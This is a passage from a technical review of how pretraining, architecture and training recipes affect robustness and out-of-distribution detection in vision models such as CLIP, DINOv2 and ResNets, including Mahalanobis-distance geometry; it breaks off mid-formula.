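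Two of the earlier results on scores fit the hypothesis. Sun and colleagues observed shorter feature vectors for OOD images, as expected if familiar features were missing. In Ren and colleagues' breakdown by direction, CIFAR-10 images stood out only where the variance was largest, but a network with features for novel content should have shown differences in other directions too. This evidence is indirect, since a distance can be large because a feature is either too strong or too weak.

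If the hypothesis is right, detectors should fail on pictures that mix familiar and novel content. A truck with a bicycle leaning against it activates all the usual truck features, so the familiarity score stays high and the detector accepts the picture. Test sets such as NINCO contain no such pictures, so they cannot be used to test for this failure.

A foundation model can react differently from a task-specific network if it learned a feature for bicycles during pretraining. That feature is inactive on the task's cats and trucks, so a distance score can detect when a bicycle activates it. The logits may still not reflect it, because a head trained only on cats and trucks had no examples from which to learn a useful weight for that feature.

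### Texture as a shortcut

Broad pretraining discourages a shortcut when the wider data include cases where the shortcut fails. For example, a network can't identify trucks by their wheels alone if its training data also include bicycles that are labeled or captioned as such. Texture is the most studied shortcut in vision.

In 2019 Geirhos and other researchers introduced a cue-conflict test, which uses images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the surface of a clock. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives the usual measure:

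shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where the two numbers count the images that a model classifies by shape and by texture. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture on 70–80% of trials. People mostly choose the shape.

More recent work has cast doubt on the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture fills the background as well as the object, which strengthens its signal. They also point out that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have prompted them to look for shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* supports the first point, since removing the background texture raised the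 measured shape bias of ordinary networks by as much as training on stylised images did.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. They smoothed away texture with a filter. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a coarse grid for the overall outline and a fine one for local parts. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without the overall outline, but only 28% without local shape. Twenty human participants kept 76% without local shape. The network evidently relied on one narrow cue, local shape.

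The same architecture kept 62% without local shape when trained with a modern recipe. Burgert and colleagues attribute this to stronger regularisation, more varied image alterations and longer training. So a network can lose much of its dependence on local shape without web-scale data. Models trained on images and text came closest to the human pattern, which is consistent with a further benefit from broad pretraining.

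Direct evidence that CLIP prefers shape is mixed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports no clear shape preference across OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of CLIP, on the cue-conflict test. The paper treats this as a failure of the test, because earlier work had found that training on captions favours shape, and it proposes a replacement benchmark. The preference may instead be weaker than the earlier work suggested.

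### Effective robustness

A model's accuracy on shifted data is easier to interpret than its preference for a cue. The measurements here concern generalisation under covariate shift, not detection.

Raw accuracy on shifted images is misleading, since a better classifier usually does better everywhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a strong correlation between ID and OOD accuracy across architectures, training set sizes and training durations. It held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, but was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for a set of tissue images. Effective robustness is the accuracy under shift beyond what ID accuracy predicts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, write it as

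ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

where the function β, fitted to a set of baseline models, converts ID accuracy into expected accuracy under shift.

ImageNetV2, for example, is a second test set collected in nearly the same way as the original ImageNet test set. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on it, while the CLIP models lose about 6. If β predicts 63% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 75% on ImageNet, a CLIP model that gets 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points. Fang and colleagues write that several years of robustness research had not produced such a gain on this test set.

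Effective robustness depends on the baseline being meaningful. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with nuisance features can make models with higher ID accuracy do worse under shift, reversing the usual correlation. A model can also gain effective robustness by getting worse. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred wordings of CLIP's class names, and some raised its effective robustness, but only as much as mixing the model's answers with random guesses would have at the same accuracy.

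### What makes CLIP robust?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its training objective, its use of language, and the size and variety of its training data, any of which could have caused its gain in robustness. Fang and colleagues tested these separately. Size alone was already an unlikely cause, because earlier work had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness about the same.

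To isolate the effect of language, researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one network to match these images with their texts and another to predict their class labels. Both had roughly the same accuracy on shifted data as other ImageNet models with similar accuracy on ImageNet, so language had added no effective robustness. Starting from the trained CLIP model's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Several other contrastive objectives, which like CLIP's pull matching pairs together and push others apart, also added little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet.

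A further experiment changed the images and kept language to a minimum. Fang and colleagues took a network pretrained on 15 million Flickr images without their captions. They fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million of these images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The result was close to that of a CLIP model trained on all 15 million images with their captions:

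| Training on the Flickr images | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then labels found by text search | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model's effective robustness was also similar to CLIP's. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution is almost entirely responsible, and that language helps mainly by making varied images easy to collect without consistent labels. The evidence is strong for models of this size but less direct for the original CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs. The second model's labels also still came from captions.

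If the data are responsible, CLIP might have learned from images much like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. A CLIP model classified about 35% of the sketches correctly when they had no close counterpart in the training data, and up to 69% when they had a near-copy.

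The researchers then removed every LAION image that was closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. Models trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so effective robustness was still about 31 points. Near-copies explain only a small part of the gain.

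The filter had left millions of other sketches and paintings in the data. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, for instance, sketches of cats could remain. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a follow-up with the same lead author, estimated that at least 6.4% of a similarly filtered training set, or about 11 million images, were renditions, meaning sketches, paintings, clip art and the like. This time the researchers removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions at 98% precision, and assembled a training set of 57 million photographs. They also removed stray images from the test sets, and trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of the same size:

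| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The ratio between the first and last rows hardly changed for training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap. They did help a little, in that models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

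These experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Fang and colleagues showed that the training distribution matters more than language, and the work on LAION narrows down which part of it matters. For renditions, CLIP needs training examples of the style but not near-copies of the test images. For unusual viewpoints and other variation among photographs, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as one trained on all of LAION. Much of the apparent generalisation to new styles is therefore familiarity with those styles from pretraining. A sketch of a turtle is a covariate shift for a task defined by photographs, but it is well within LAION's distribution.

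Data may not fully explain the difference. The developers of CLIP found that architecture and model size made no difference to its effective robustness, but *CLIMP* (2026) argues that architecture can outweigh the amount of data. Its models replace CLIP's transformers with Mamba, a different kind of sequence network. They averaged up to 35.2% on five variants of ImageNet, 2 points above the best transformer in the comparison. On one variant, ImageNet-O, they also beat a CLIP model trained on a dataset 167 times as large. The average gain is small, and the evidence that architecture can outweigh data comes from one test set and was reported by the models' own developers.

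CLIP's robustness also does not extend to every kind of shift. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that CLIP's Vision Transformers tended to be less robust to image noise than ones trained on class labels. Part of the cause was that the two groups rescale pixel values with different constants, and CLIP models became more robust when they used the other group's constants.

### Good predictions without the underlying rule

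Knowing which images are in a network's broad training set is not enough to predict which rule it will apply to a new task. Vafa and colleagues designed their inductive-bias probe to measure that rule. The probe fine-tunes separate copies of a pretrained model on many small artificial datasets, all consistent with one underlying description of the world, and compares how the copies generalize to other inputs. If the model's bias follows that description, the copies should treat two inputs alike when they are equivalent under it.

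For the planetary model mentioned earlier, a 109-million-parameter transformer, the description was Newtonian and consisted of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The model had been trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in planets' positions in new ones. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy on each of 100 datasets of 100 examples. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

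The force laws the model implied were just as erratic. Vafa and colleagues fitted formulas to its force predictions for five random samples of solar systems and got five different laws, three of which did not involve distance. A simple nearest-neighbour predictor with access to the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time. The fine-tuning data were therefore sufficient, and the problem was how the transformer generalized from them.

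Results from a model trained only on simulated orbits are limited evidence about general models, which have also learned from physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three general language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received positions from five solar systems, with 450 observations per system, and the force at ten of the observations. It then had to predict the remaining forces, though the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Within one solar system the masses are constant, so the force depends only on distance, and a single example would be enough to determine the formula. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test measured how the models used very few examples in a prompt, so it cannot show how fine-tuning would affect them.

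Pretraining can evidently help with a new task even when a network hasn't learned the right rule. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict which player had more pieces on an Othello board, a transformer reached 96% accuracy with pretraining on the game and 75% without it. But pretrained features can still omit distinctions that the pretraining objective did not need. In detection, the toy network's problem with the bicycle can therefore recur in a foundation model, though with finer distinctions.

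### Generalising and detecting

Features that make a classifier robust to a shift can also prevent a detector from finding it. Suppose a backbone computes the same features for a photograph of a turtle and a sketch of one. The classifier then labels both correctly, but a detector that relies on those features gives both the same score, so it can't distinguish the sketch from the photograph.

This is desirable under the usual benchmark convention, in which a detector should accept the sketch. But a backbone whose features ignored the differences between medical scanners would also keep the detector from flagging a scan from an unfamiliar machine, even if nobody had checked the classifier's accuracy on that machine's scans.

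A network can have robust accuracy even if its features retain style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured image similarity by the angle between feature vectors in a CLIP model, and found that neighbouring images shared both content and style. CLIP can classify sketches well while its features still record that they are sketches.

In such a model, the head can ignore style instead. If one feature represents "turtle" and another represents "sketch", the photograph lies at (1, 0) and the sketch at (1, 1). A head that gives the second feature a weight of zero produces identical logits for both pictures, so no logit-based detector can tell them apart. But the distance to the nearest training photograph is 0 for the photograph and 1 for the sketch, so a feature-based detector may reject the sketch, which is a false alarm by the usual convention. The same sensitivity could be useful to a hospital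 that wants a warning when a scan comes from an unfamiliar machine.

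## How much does pretraining improve detection, and which ingredient matters?

Pretrained features help a detector most on near-OOD inputs, since earlier detectors already handled far-OOD ones well. In 2021, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect CIFAR-10 images as OOD for a CIFAR-100 classifier. This raised the best AUROC on the task from about 85% to 95.5%. Placing a convolutional ResNet in front of the transformer layers raised it to 96.2%. *OODformer* (Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2021) got 96.1% on the same task with a similar model.

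### Photographs and genomes

The gain was smaller or absent on easier inputs. On house numbers, the fine-tuned transformer scored 97.8%, slightly below the almost 99% that earlier methods had reached. On photographs of places, which are harder to tell from CIFAR-100, it scored 94%, against 82% for an earlier method. Even with an AUROC of 96%, a threshold that caught 95% of the CIFAR-10 images wrongly rejected 19% of the CIFAR-100 images.

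Some of the remaining errors come from the test data. The CIFAR-10 images that the detector scored as most familiar included a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer. Foxes and kangaroos are CIFAR-100 classes, so accepting both images was correct. Other errors involved vans, which CIFAR-10 labels as automobiles and CIFAR-100 includes among its buses. The house numbers scored as most familiar were wiggly 2s, 5s and 6s, which resembled pictures of worms.

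Fort and colleagues also gave the detector a few examples of the OOD classes. They trained a new linear head on the network's features, with one output for each of the 100 CIFAR-100 (ID) classes and ten CIFAR-10 (OOD) classes. The familiarity score was the total probability of the ID classes. Without these examples, the fine-tuned network had scored 96.2% using the Mahalanobis distance.

| Example images per OOD class | AUROC, network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, network not fine-tuned |
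|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 88.7% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 97.7% |

Ten images, one per class, removed about two-thirds of the remaining error. But the OOD test images came from the same ten classes, so the experiment measures how well a pretrained network can learn new classes from a few examples. It gives little evidence about detecting kinds of input that nobody anticipated.

The second domain was genomics, where a classifier assigns short DNA sequences to known classes of bacteria. In real samples, 60–80% of the sequences can come from unstudied bacteria. The benchmark uses ten classes discovered before 2011 as ID data and 60 discovered after 2016 as OOD test data. Fort and colleagues hid 15% of the letters in each sequence, trained a transformer to predict them, and then fine-tuned it to recognise the ten known classes. Compared with an earlier convolutional network,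 the transformer raised the AUROC from 65% to 77% using the Mahalanobis distance and from 66% to 74% using the maximum softmax probability.

The pretrained model's errors were also easier to explain. One would expect a detector to recognise bacteria as OOD more easily the more they differ genetically from the known classes. With the Mahalanobis distance, the pretrained transformer showed this relationship, but the convolutional network did not.

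This result is weak evidence about broad pretraining, because the transformer learned from the task's own sequences and unlabelled validation data, which included OOD bacteria other than those in the test. The compared models also had different architectures. The result suggests that predicting hidden letters can add useful features even without a large outside dataset, but confirming this would have required a transformer trained only on the ten labels.

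### Architecture

The rise from 85% to 96% on photographs has a similar problem. The older result came from a different architecture and a different detector, a classifier trained jointly with a generative model. Fort and colleagues therefore fine-tuned several other networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and tested them against CIFAR-10 in the same way:

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, maximum softmax probability |
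|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet with 50 layers | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| ResNet with 101 layers, three times as wide | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Vision Transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Vision Transformer behind a ResNet | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |

The smaller ResNet did worse than the earlier record of 85%, so pretraining on 21,000 categories does not guarantee good near-OOD detection. The MLP-Mixer did almost as well as the Vision Transformer, although it uses ordinary fully connected layers instead of attention to pass information between parts of an image. This counts against Koner and colleagues' explanation of their result, that attention lets a transformer relate the parts of an object across the whole image. Combining distant parts of an image could still help detection, since the MLP-Mixer also does this in every block, while a convolution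 combines only neighbouring parts.

The improvement is hard to divide between architecture and pretraining. Koner and colleagues list 78% as an earlier result for the maximum softmax probability on this task. The smaller pretrained ResNet reached 81%, and the Vision Transformer reached 92%. Attributing about 3 points to pretraining and 11 to architecture assumes that the transformer would have kept its lead without pretraining, but Koner and colleagues regard pretraining on large datasets as a precondition for using transformers.

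*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) supports their view. It tested four Vision Transformers trained only on ImageNet, with ImageNet as the task. These transformers classified more accurately than the ResNets in the study but were no better at detection. Four models are a small sample, and the task was not CIFAR-100. Even so, the transformer's large advantage on CIFAR-100 probably came from the combination of architecture and broad pretraining.

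Convolutional networks can also match or outperform transformers. In *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on three frozen backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Using the energy score, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 93.0%, compared with 89.8% for a large Vision Transformer and 89.2% for a combination of ResNet and transformer. On NINCO, with ImageNet as the task, all three scored between 95% and 96%.

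The order reversed when the networks were fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and scored with the Mahalanobis distance. ConvNeXt then got 91.3%, while the two models with transformer layers got 97.9% and 96.2%. Architecture may therefore matter mainly because it affects how a network changes during fine-tuning, although the change in scoring method could also explain part of the reversal. All these comparisons use released models, which differ in training procedure as well as architecture.

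### Labels, captions or images alone

The labels in ImageNet-21k may also have contributed to the gain, since they include many of the categories that the detector later has to reject. To test this, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a Vision Transformer pretrained with DINO, which trains a network without labels to give matching outputs for different views of the same image. They compared it with a transformer pretrained with labels, stopping that model's fine-tuning early so that both reached about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The AUROC was 88.8% with DINO and 93.1% with labels. Labels therefore helped, but pretraining without them still beat the earlier record of 85%.

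The difference of about 4 points may not be due to labels alone. Fort and colleagues describe the DINO model as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but Adaloglou and colleagues list DINO among the models pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. If the second description is right, the DINO model learned from about 1.3 million images, while the label-pretrained model learned from about 14 million. Early stopping also matched the two models only in accuracy. Further fine-tuning raised the label-pretrained model's AUROC by another 2.5 points, so the amount of fine-tuning also affects AUROC.

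Adaloglou and colleagues found the opposite when they compared Vision Transformers of the same size without fine-tuning, using the distance to the nearest training image. DINO, which learns without labels, beat label-based pretraining on the same ImageNet images, both when CIFAR-10 was in-distribution and CIFAR-100 was out-of-distribution and when the two were swapped. Learning to predict 1,000 labels may discard details that a different task later needs, as in the example of the network that learned only about wheels.

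Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extended the comparison to newer models. They tested six frozen Vision Transformers of the same size with ImageNet as the task:

- DINO and its successor DINOv2, both pretrained on images without labels. DINOv2 also learns to fill in hidden parts of an image.
- MAE, which learns only by reconstructing hidden parts of an image.
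- Three models trained on images with captions: the original CLIP, an open version of it, and SigLIP, a variant with a different training loss.

Zhao and colleagues scored DINO, DINOv2 and MAE with the k-nearest-neighbour distance. For the three caption-trained models, they reported the best of four scores, including that distance. DINOv2 did best, with an average FPR95 of 29% over test sets of plants and animals, two kinds of scenes, and textures. SigLIP averaged 54%. A network trained only on ImageNet, which counts as task-specific here, had an FPR95 of 38% with the nearest-neighbour distance. Broad pretraining therefore beat task-specific training with DINOv2 but not with SigLIP.

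Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. Captions describe an image as a whole and rarely mention fine details, so training on them does little to make a model retain those details, whereas training a model to fill in hidden parts of an image requires them. This is plausible, but the study compared finished models that had also been trained on different images, so it cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

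The largest reported difference needs more caution. On two harder test sets, ImageNet-O and NINCO, Zhao and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 8.9% for DINOv2 and 77% for SigLIP. It would be odd for DINOv2 to do so much better on the harder sets than on the easier ones. The 8.9% figure also conflicts with a count by Bitterwolf and colleagues, cited by Adaloglou and colleagues, in which 20.5% of ImageNet-O overlaps with ImageNet's own classes. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images should accept most of the overlapping images too, which would put its FPR95 on ImageNet-O close to 20%. Even with no errors on NINCO, the average would be close to 10%.

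Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 classes from OpenImages, another photograph collection, as the task and closely related classes as OOD inputs. In this test, DINOv2 had an FPR95 of 17%, compared with 30% for the best CLIP-based method and 33% for the network pretrained on ImageNet. DINOv2's advantage on fine distinctions is therefore probably real, though smaller than the figures for ImageNet-O and NINCO suggest.

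The choice of score can remove much of this advantage. With the energy score instead of the nearest-neighbour distance, DINOv2's average FPR95 on the four easier sets was 52%, about the same as CLIP's 53% with the maximum logit. DINOv2's features evidently contained information about unfamiliar images that its logits did not.

The CLIP results also depend on model size. Adaloglou and colleagues' largest CLIP model, with about 1.8 billion parameters, was better at detection than models trained with labels on ImageNet, even when ImageNet was the task. Zhao and colleagues compared models with about 86 million parameters, so their ranking may not hold for larger models.

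A large pretrained model does not protect a detector against deliberate manipulation. Adaloglou and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and adjusted the pixels of each one over 250 steps, until its features in the largest CLIP model resembled those of a randomly chosen CIFAR-100 image. In one example, a photograph still looked like a deer, but its features resembled those of an apple. They left the target image out of the detector's stored examples, so a match with that one image could not explain the result. The AUROC fell from 87.6% to 50.3% for the nearest-neighbour score and from 94.2% to 49.5% for a score based on class names, both about chance.

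### Is a better classifier also a better detector?

Many networks that detect OOD inputs well also classify ID inputs well. If accuracy predicted detection, an engineer could choose the most accurate classifier without testing it on OOD data. Krumpl and colleagues say that many people assume accuracy does predict detection, and they trace this assumption partly to two papers. In 2022 Vaze and colleagues found a significant correlation between accuracy on known classes and the ability to recognise unknown ones. In 2023 Galil and colleagues found a similar relationship across many pretrained networks when they used the maximum softmax probability as the detection score.

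Adaloglou and colleagues found an even closer relationship between accuracy and AUROC among CLIP models. They measured 25 frozen backbones on four benchmarks: ImageNet against ImageNet-O, ImageNet against NINCO, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. For the CLIP models, a straight line fitted to accuracy and AUROC accounted for at least 92% of the variation in AUROC on every benchmark (R² ≥ 0.92). On the CIFAR benchmarks, R² was 0.95 for CLIP models and 0.82 for models pretrained on ImageNet.

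Part of this agreement comes from how they measured the two quantities. They classified each image using the classes of its 20 nearest training images in feature space, and scored its unfamiliarity using its similarity to the nearest one. Both measures improve if images of the same class lie close together and other images lie farther away. The CLIP models also differed in size and in the amount of training data, either of which could improve both accuracy and detection. The correlation therefore does not show that raising a given model's accuracy will improve its detection.

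In another experiment in the same paper, Adaloglou and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to guess a label for every ImageNet training image, then trained a linear head on the guesses. Compared with using the text encoder directly, this raised the largest model's average AUROC by 3.4 points but its accuracy by only 0.5 points. For two smaller CLIP models, accuracy fell on average while AUROC rose. The features stayed the same, so changing the head was enough to improve detection without improving classification.

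Krumpl and colleagues tested the assumption more directly. Earlier studies had compared networks with different architectures and sizes, but they kept both fixed and varied only the training procedure. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Some had learned from altered or blended images, some from comparisons between images before learning the labels, and some from images designed to mislead the network (adversarial training). Others used modern recipes that combine several techniques to raise accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on each network, with eight OOD test sets ranging from NINCO to handwritten digits and artificial images.

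Averaged over the detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy at first and then fell slightly. Up to the standard network's accuracy of 76.2%, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Most of the networks in this range had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08. Over all the networks it was 0.04, so accuracy hardly predicted detection performance. Calibration, meaning how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, did not predict it much better.

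Individual training recipes affected detection much more than these correlations suggest. Replacing the ordinary recipe with TorchVision 2, a popular modern one, raised a network's accuracy from 75.9% to 80.9% but lowered its average AUROC from 88.9% to 74.3%.

Techniques that blend training examples are part of the reason. MixUp averages two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels accordingly, and TorchVision 2 combines both with other techniques. These methods discourage a network from producing extreme outputs, so the highest logits for ID and OOD images become more alike. With photographs of plants and animals as OOD data, the FPR95 of the maximum logit was 31% for the standard network, 58% with MixUp, 71% with CutMix and 78% with TorchVision 2. Scores based on distances and other statistics of the features worsened less.

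### Why accuracy helps some detectors more than others

Accuracy can affect detection directly, because some detectors find it hard to distinguish OOD inputs from ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong. AUROC is an average over ID inputs, so it can be split into two parts:

AUROC = a × AUROC_correct + (1 − a) × AUROC_incorrect

where a is the classifier's accuracy, and the two terms on the right compare OOD inputs with correctly and incorrectly classified ID inputs. Krumpl and colleagues report both for three detectors, averaged over their networks and test sets:

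| Detector | AUROC_correct | AUROC_incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM, which compares feature statistics from several layers | 89.7% | 89.7% |

If accuracy rises from 76% to 81% and nothing else changes, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rises from 85.2% to 86.3%, because fewer ID images are misclassified. The AUROC of the nearest-neighbour distance rises by about a quarter of a point, and that of GRAM does not change. This helps explain why studies that relied on the maximum softmax probability found that accuracy mattered. The direct benefit of higher accuracy is small compared with the effect of the training recipe, which changed the average AUROC by more than 14 points in the comparison above.

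No detector was best for every network. SCALE, which rescales a network's features before computing an energy score, had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, but that rank was only about fifth. Like several other leading methods, it did very well on the standard network and much worse on some others. Researchers usually develop and test detectors on the standard network, which may explain why these methods do so well on it. GRAM was more consistent, losing less than 2 points on average when the network changed.

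Krumpl and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The type of OOD data explained 34%, the network alone 10%, and the detector alone 7%. The particular combination of network and detector explained 21%. When they left out the near-OOD sets, on which all the detectors struggled, the combination's share rose to about a third.

Their 56 networks were trained only on ImageNet, but the choice of detector matters at least as much for some foundation models. Using the largest CLIP model and CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Adaloglou and colleagues got an AUROC of 73.1% from the Mahalanobis distance and 96.3% from the relative Mahalanobis distance, with the same frozen features and labels. This 23-point difference is about twice the improvement that first drew attention to pretrained transformers. Comparing backbones with a single detector can therefore rank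 a good backbone last.

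## Which properties of a feature space make unfamiliar inputs detectable?

Pretraining affects detection through the geometry of the features, meaning how the images of each class spread around their mean and where unfamiliar images fall relative to them. The Mahalanobis distance depends only on this geometry. Even if a backbone's features contain plenty of information about unfamiliar images, the score can fail by giving the wrong weight to the directions that contain that information.

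### Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions

In a feature space with d dimensions, the shared covariance matrix Σ has d perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_d, called eigenvectors, along which the features are uncorrelated. The variances along them are the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, ordered from largest to smallest, and together they form the spectrum of the matrix. As Janiak and colleagues write it, the squared Mahalanobis distance from class c is then a sum:

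MD_c(z) = (u₁ · (z − μ_c))² / λ₁ + … + (u_d · (z − μ_c))² / λ_d

Each term in the distance from an ID image to the mean of its own class averages 1, so a direction in which images hardly differ contributes as much to the total as the direction in which they differ most.

A low-variance direction can provide most of the evidence that an input is unfamiliar, because even a small difference is strong evidence when familiar inputs almost never differ in that respect. Suppose an automobile lies 0.5 units from the mean of the pickup trucks. This displacement adds 0.25/4 ≈ 0.06 to the squared Mahalanobis distance if it lies along a direction with a variance of 4, but 0.25/0.01 = 25 if the variance is 0.01.

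Low-variance directions can also contribute most of the noise, because there are so many of them. With 768 directions, a common number, the squared distance of an ID image averages 768. If the features are Gaussian, its standard deviation is √(2 × 768), or about 39, so the automobile's extra 25 is easy to miss. With only 50 directions, including the useful one, the standard deviation would be 10 and the automobile would stand out. The distance is also sensitive to errors in estimating small variances. If a variance of 0.01 is estimated as 0.005 from the training images, every contribution along that direction doubles, while an error of 0.005 in a variance of 4 makes almost no difference.

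Which directions in feature space help detect unfamiliar inputs depends on the backbone. In Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier, the 120 directions with the largest variance carried the signal, and the others obscured it. Janiak and colleagues recomputed FPR95 for several backbones using only the highest-variance directions, then only the lowest. Some backbones came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. A Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k did best mainly with low-variance directions. Always discarding low-variance directions would therefore help some backbones and harm others.

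Detection depends on how much the scores of individual ID and OOD images overlap, so a large average difference between the two groups is not enough either. One version of BEiTv2, a Vision Transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, had a larger average difference along many directions than another version did, but its FPR95 was no better.

### The same score on different backbones

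Janiak and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance and its relative version on 22 publicly available transformers from seven families. Some had learned from class labels, some from captions and some from images alone, and many had undergone fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, the ID data in every test. There were five OOD sets: NINCO, SSB-hard, photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist), varied web photographs (OpenImages-O) and textures. The average FPR95 over these sets differed widely, as five of the backbones show:

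| Backbone | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Large Vision Transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K | 25.3% | 26.9% |
| DINOv2, not fine-tuned | 33.8% | 41.4% |
| BEiTv2, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k | 43.6% | 33.1% |
| Vision Transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21k only | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| EVA02, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k | 56.5% | 36.7% |

EVA02 detects OOD images very poorly with the plain distance, but subtracting the global distance lowers its FPR95 by 20 points, so its features already contained much of the necessary information. The subtraction generally helped most with backbones that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. DINOv2 is an exception, since it had no such fine-tuning and the subtraction made its detection worse, possibly because OOD images differ from ImageNet in directions where the ImageNet classes do not differ from one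 another, which the relative distance ignores.

The variants of the score also depend on different parts of the geometry, so no one geometry suits them all equally. Across the backbones, the relative distance was most closely related to how images spread within their classes. The global distance was related mainly to the overall spread of the features and the spread of the class means. The plain class-conditional distance fell between the two.

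Janiak and colleagues report that models pretrained on large, diverse collections had richer variation within classes than models trained on smaller ones. The spectrum of their features also changed less when OOD images replaced the training images. The study compared finished models that also differed in training procedure, so it does not isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

### Local dimension and the within-class spectrum

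Two properties of the ID features were especially informative together. The first is local intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent ways in which images near a given image vary. A feature vector may have 768 numbers, but if nearby photographs differ only in viewing angle and lighting, they occupy a surface with far fewer dimensions.

The number of neighbours at different distances reveals the dimension. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface, it multiplies the number by four, and in m dimensions by 2ᵐ. With r_j as the distance from z to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

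LID_k(z) = −1 / (average of log(r_j / r_k) for j = 1, …, k)

To see why this works, suppose the number of neighbours grows as the m-th power of the radius. Then (r_j / r_k)ᵐ = j/k, so log(r_j / r_k) = log(j/k) / m. For large k, the average of log(j/k) is about −1, so the estimate is close to m. Janiak and colleagues used k = 50 and averaged the estimates over the dataset.

The second property is the slope of the within-class spectrum, which describes how quickly the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of images around their class means fall from one direction to the next. The slope s comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the variances:

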